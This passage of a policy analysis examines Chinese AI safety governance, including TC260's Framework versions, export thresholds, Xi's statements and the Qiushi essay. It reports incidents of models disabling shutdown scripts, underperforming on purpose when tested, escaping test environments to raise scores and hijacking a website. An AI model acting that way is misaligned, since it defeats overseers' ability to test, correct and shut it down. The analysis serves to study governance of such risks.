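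Webster also warns against assuming that a crackdown is inevitable. Companies may close their models for business reasons, as Alibaba did with the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 before it returned to open weights with Qwen 3.8. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS instead sees the October draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open models. The draft does give officials the legal means to make such a shift, since they could end the automatic licences for some or all models without changing the thresholds. So far, the terms for open release support Webster's view.

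### What the commerce ministry can add

The case shows that Chinese officials can write capability thresholds into a rule within months, consult the leading developers, and impose a related duty on them at once. They needed no new AI law, because the Foreign Trade Law already lets the commerce ministry, working with other departments, decide which technologies companies may export.

That legal basis also limits the ministry's power, which begins when technology goes abroad. Like the CAC, the ministry therefore cannot make a developer stop training a model, and the draft gives it no role in testing one.

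The thresholds might be more useful to the CAC than to the ministry that wrote them, because they would help the CAC pick out the few filed models that need specialist tests. The CAC could require dangerous capability evaluations before launch for any model above 10^26 operations or 2 trillion parameters, and use specialist tests to find smaller models that are dangerous in one field. Companies have to work out a model's operations and parameter count anyway to know whether they must register an export.

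## What official statements show about priorities

Regulators are unlikely to redirect the filing system unless China's leaders treat catastrophic risk as a security priority. Official warnings have become more explicit since 2024, and in November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal published an essay on AI that mentioned a threat to human survival. But the most explicit warnings are in non-binding documents, and the rules that carry penalties contain little about such dangers.

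### Three versions of the safety framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is the best record of how official thinking has changed, because the committee has revised it every September since 2024.

The biggest change concerns loss of control. Version 1.0 acknowledged that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times. Version 2.0 added that this could follow a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. An expert commentary on the CAC's website later said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development.

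By 2026, TC260 could cite incidents in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*. Some models had reportedly disabled the script meant to shut them down, others had deliberately done worse when they noticed they were being tested, and some had broken out of their test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores. The preface describes AI as beginning to improve itself recursively, and calls for vigilance about whether its development will outrun human foresight and control. This version is more useful to a regulator, because it is much easier to test whether a model disables a shutdown script than whether it is self-aware.

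The first two versions of the framework both covered the danger that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. In Version 3.0's section on cyberattacks, TC260 warns that attackers can now order complex attacks in plain language and might build autonomous cyberweapons. It adds that an AI agent with a legitimate task could decide by itself to attack another system, in the worst case causing widespread damage without warning.

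TC260 paid more attention to open models in version 2.0, where Sheehan and Singer saw growing concern about their abuse. In version 3.0 it criticises both open and closed models. The developer of a closed model sets its safety rules alone, and outsiders find them hard to audit. Users of an open model can remove its safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy. TC260 lists these as parallel shortcomings, although only the one affecting open models is irreversible.

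Version 2.0 also introduced principles for grading risks, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes. In version 3.0, the grade depends on where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is, and the safeguards should match the grade. The first two criteria describe deployment. A very capable model that a company runs only in its own laboratory has few users and may have no sensitive application, so it would get a high grade only if officials gave enough weight to its intelligence.

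The drafters' priorities are hardest to determine from one long sentence in the general principles of version 3.0. It calls for active research into shared norms for dealing with catastrophic risk, but it also makes innovation and development the "first task" (第一要务) and describes preventing risk as the starting point and ultimate aim. Officials could quote this sentence in support of either priority. The wording on catastrophic risk is weak because it calls for research into norms that others would then have to accept.

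The Framework is partly a diplomatic document. According to the English text in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), TC260 wrote the first version to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and promote consensus among governments, international organisations and companies. Version 3.0 comes with a complete English translation, and its list of security risks includes foreign export controls that cut off supplies of chips and software, a complaint aimed at the United States. Some of the language on catastrophic risk may also be meant for foreign readers, which would make it weaker evidence of what officials will demand from Chinese companies.

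### How guidance becomes a yardstick

Companies can't simply ignore the Framework, even though it isn't law. In an interview with state television's *新闻1+1* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, called it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. Wen added that following it helps a company win users' trust.

If an agent ignored a shutdown command and disabled a hospital's network, investigators might find no binding rule on how the developer should have tested the shutdown mechanism. They could still compare the developer's precautions with those in the Framework and ask why the developer had taken fewer. Other developers would notice and start keeping records of their own tests. TC260 could then write the tests into a standard, and the CAC could ask for the results at filing.

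This only works if someone has defined the tests. When officials presented version 3.0, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support centre said that compliance testing was still incomplete. According to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang wanted regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities could work the same way.

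Some warnings in official guidance do not become duties. TC260 left its 2024 warning about weapons and self-replication out of the national standard. Geopolitechs wrote in 2025 that the CAC was in no hurry to issue more binding rules and was maintaining its influence by updating the Framework each year. The CAC has since issued binding rules on human-like services, so it is still willing to impose new duties. But it chose to address emotional dependence in those rules rather than loss of control, which the Framework had included since 2024.

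### Xi's remarks

Xi Jinping's statements carry the most authority. At the Politburo session in April 2025, he called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he told an international audience that AI should "always remain under human control" and that the authorities should pay close attention to its risks.

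The first of the four points in the Shanghai speech was openness and innovation, and the second was awareness of risk and keeping AI safe and controllable. The other two concerned exchange between civilisations and global governance. The order doesn't prove that innovation matters more to Xi, but it matches the Framework's description of innovation as the first task.

Xi's phrases quickly spread to other documents. Framework 3.0 and the November essay in the party journal both call, in almost identical words, for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response that keeps AI under human control. This shows that Xi's language reaches the people who write technical guidance, which matters if they are to turn it into standards. But the three texts are not independent evidence of concern, because a drafter who copies an approved sentence may have thought hard about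 loss of control or may only be following the party line.

### The security minister and the planning agency

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on AI risks in the CAC's own journal on 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released Framework 3.0. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reprints a long extract. Chen listed six risks:

1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and threaten political security.
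2. AI makes cyberattacks easier, faster and more automated.
3. Foreign spies collect more data, and careless Chinese users leak it to foreign AI products.
4. Some countries use their lead in AI to hold back others.
5. Biased algorithms, misuse of personal data and unclear responsibility strain the governance of society.
6. AI changes how wars are fought.

Neither loss of control nor biological weapons has its own heading among the six. Five of the risks at least partly involve hostile or foreign actors. Even the warning about cyberattacks, the closest to catastrophic risk, used two American models as its examples. Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used them against China.

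But four days later, Chen's ministry publicised a case in which AI had "hijacked" a website and secretly built an "underground forum", according to 中新网's *AI"劫持"网站并偷建"地下论坛"* (2026). So the ministry pays some attention to what AI systems do on their own, even if its minister put other dangers first.

If Chinese leaders think the danger comes mainly from foreign models, they have little reason to change the filing system. Officials can keep a foreign chatbot off the Chinese market, but they can't make an American company test a hacking model that it never offers there. Leaders may instead encourage Chinese companies to build equally capable models for defence, which would increase the number of dangerous models.

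On 3 November, the state planning agency announced that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. Taken literally, "whole life cycle" would include training and internal use, which the Interim Measures exempt. This could make it the most useful of the recent promises. But standards that cover every stage could still deal mainly with content, data protection and ordinary cybersecurity. Officials had already described Framework 3.0 in similar terms, and it recommends that companies build security into design, development, launch, operation and withdrawal.

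### The *Qiushi* essay

The most alarming passage appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, which could even threaten human survival.

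According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan considers the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to have appeared in such an authoritative outlet. The post also cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

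The rest of the essay gives further reason for caution. The passage on human survival comes at the end of a paragraph that also covers deepfakes, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan proposes "red lines" that nobody may cross, but also wants to leave companies reasonable room to experiment and does not call for AI development to slow down. The essay recommends starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, so cooperation on the gravest danger it mentions would have to wait until countries trust one another more.

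The essay is about global governance. It contains no instructions for the officials who approve chatbots in Beijing or Hangzhou, and it names no Chinese agency, budget or deadline. It matters as evidence mainly because editors at the party's most important journal were willing to print the passage. Officials who want stricter tests can now cite it without seeming to repeat an American concern.

### AI adoption and the proposed slowdown

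While these warnings were appearing, the government was pushing AI into nearly every part of the economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched "AI Plus", which *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) describes as an umbrella strategy for spreading AI through industry, government, research and everyday life. By June 2026 more than 500 million people in China used AI products, according to Chen's article, and models processed over 140 trillion tokens a day.

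Some officials present safety as a condition for this growth. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), a report by the industry ministry's research institute, argues that AI can develop sustainably only if a "safety core" is built into the "flywheel" of innovation and use. The institute also admits that defences are still experimental, that testing is getting harder and that older methods of management don't fit AI well. China is spreading the most capable agents while it works on better tests, whereas a government that put catastrophic risk first might wait for those tests.

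In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed to "pace the frontier", or slow the development of the most advanced AI. The heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. China's state-run Global Times called Anthropic's appeals to slow AI a Cold War tactic, and China rejected what it saw as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). The columnist, Catherine Thorbecke, argues that Beijing worries more immediately about people using AI to tear society apart than about rogue agents.

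As an alternative, Beijing backed a framework led by the United Nations, saying that no country or company could solve the problem alone, according to Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework Amid Rising Concerns* (2026). This proposal was less demanding, since UN talks can go on for years without anyone stopping a training run.

Chinese leaders could reject the pause and still believe the danger is real. A country that is behind has reason to distrust a pause proposed by the leading company, especially when that company's government restricts the country's access to chips. President Trump had also dismissed the warnings, so Washington had not offered Beijing a mutual slowdown. China's response to a proposal that let both governments verify compliance would be a better test of how seriously its leaders take the danger.

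The two governments have since taken a small step towards one. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. The American treasury secretary said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs, so it is unclear whether the two sides agreed to anything that would affect a Chinese developer.

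Chinese state media have also presented a powerful open model as evidence of good governance. The Global Times article *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) praised Moonshot's Kimi K3 as the world's largest open-source model, in a passage on how strength at home gives governance a solid foundation. A month later, TC260's Framework 3.0 listed the weaknesses of open models.

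### What has followed the statements

Speeches, essays and TC260 guidance can't create a fine or a budget unless a ministry or the legislature acts on them. The table ranks the main statements roughly by authority and gives the closest measure that followed each, though the statement did not necessarily cause the measure.

| Statement | Closest measure since then | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
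| Politburo session, April 2025 | Rules on reporting network incidents; emergency guidelines for generative AI | Some duties after an incident, none after a worrying test |
| Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Guidance only |
| Planning agency, November 2026 | The promised law and standards are still to come | None yet |
| Chen Yixin's article, September 2026 | Draft ban on exporting technology that generates malicious code | Would apply only to exports |
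| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | No specific measure | None |

The April 2025 session has the strongest record of follow-up, partly because ministries have had longer to respond. The Cybersecurity Law's new article on AI also came after the session, but it imposes no duties on developers.

The statements also leave open which ministry would lead. The CAC has the strongest claim within China, because it runs filing and supervises TC260. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the CAC's data and technology support centre and the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies helped to draft version 3.0. But the planning agency has now promised its own safety standards, the industry ministry has a larger role in the ethics review of research, and the Ministry of State Security is issuing public warnings. A foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told the United Nations in August that China was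 accelerating research into broader AI legislation.

So far this looks more like overlap than open rivalry between the agencies. Chen chose the CAC's journal for the article on AI risks, and the planning agency and the industry ministry issued the May guidelines on agents jointly with the CAC. The agencies may compete for leadership only when there is a new power to assign, such as the authority to stop a training run.

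The choice of agency would affect which dangers get measured, and none of the three candidates specialises in pathogens. The Cyberspace Administration of China knows how to examine AI models' answers about politics. The Ministry of State Security would probably concentrate on spies and foreign attacks. The industry ministry has better access to engineers, but it also wants the industry to grow.

Geopolitechs expected the World AI Cooperation Organization to become China's main institution for AI safety, comparable to the British and American testing institutes. Under that arrangement, the CAC would keep control of domestic regulation. An international organisation could help spread common tests, but is badly placed to tell a leading Chinese company that its model has failed one.

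### Two readings and how to tell them apart

There is a good case that priorities have shifted. In two years, the Framework went from discussing a future AI that might seek power to describing models that had disabled their shutdown scripts. Xi has since made human control a public theme, and *Qiushi* has printed a warning about human survival. In China, statements by top leaders often come before rules, and lower-level officials watch them closely. On this reading, binding duties have only been delayed.

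The other reading is that Chinese leaders take the dangers seriously but expect to manage them while AI spreads. Chinese policymakers largely see AI as a "powerful but governable technology", according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA (2026). This would explain why they warn about loss of control while promoting agents and rejecting a slowdown. It also fits how companies behave. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports, and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". TC260 had asked for vigilance about the same development two months earlier.

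The second reading fits the evidence somewhat better. Leaders would issue warnings whether they had put catastrophic risk first or thought it manageable and wanted companies to be careful, so the warnings do little to show which is true. Decisions that sacrificed other goals for safety would be stronger evidence, and the government has not yet accepted slower adoption or stopped an open release because of a dangerous capability. Still, awareness of the risk has clearly grown, and an incident inside China could quickly change how much leaders are willing to give up for safety.

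Several steps would be strong evidence of a real shift:

- TC260 publishes a draft standard with a numerical limit on a dangerous capability, such as how much a model improves a novice's results in a biology task.
- A binding rule, perhaps in the planned AI law, covers training and internal use.
- The government names a lead agency for catastrophic risk and gives it a budget, specialist testers and secure laboratories.
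- The commerce ministry delays or refuses an open release because of a test result.
- A ministry publicly names a Chinese model as dangerous and orders its developer to fix it.

The opposite outcome would also be visible. The planning agency's life-cycle standards might cover mainly content and data, or TC260 might publish a fourth Framework in September 2027 with a longer list of dangers while filing still requires no related test. Refusals are harder to observe because the CAC announces only successful filings. A new national standard is a better sign to watch for because TC260 normally publishes a draft for comment first.
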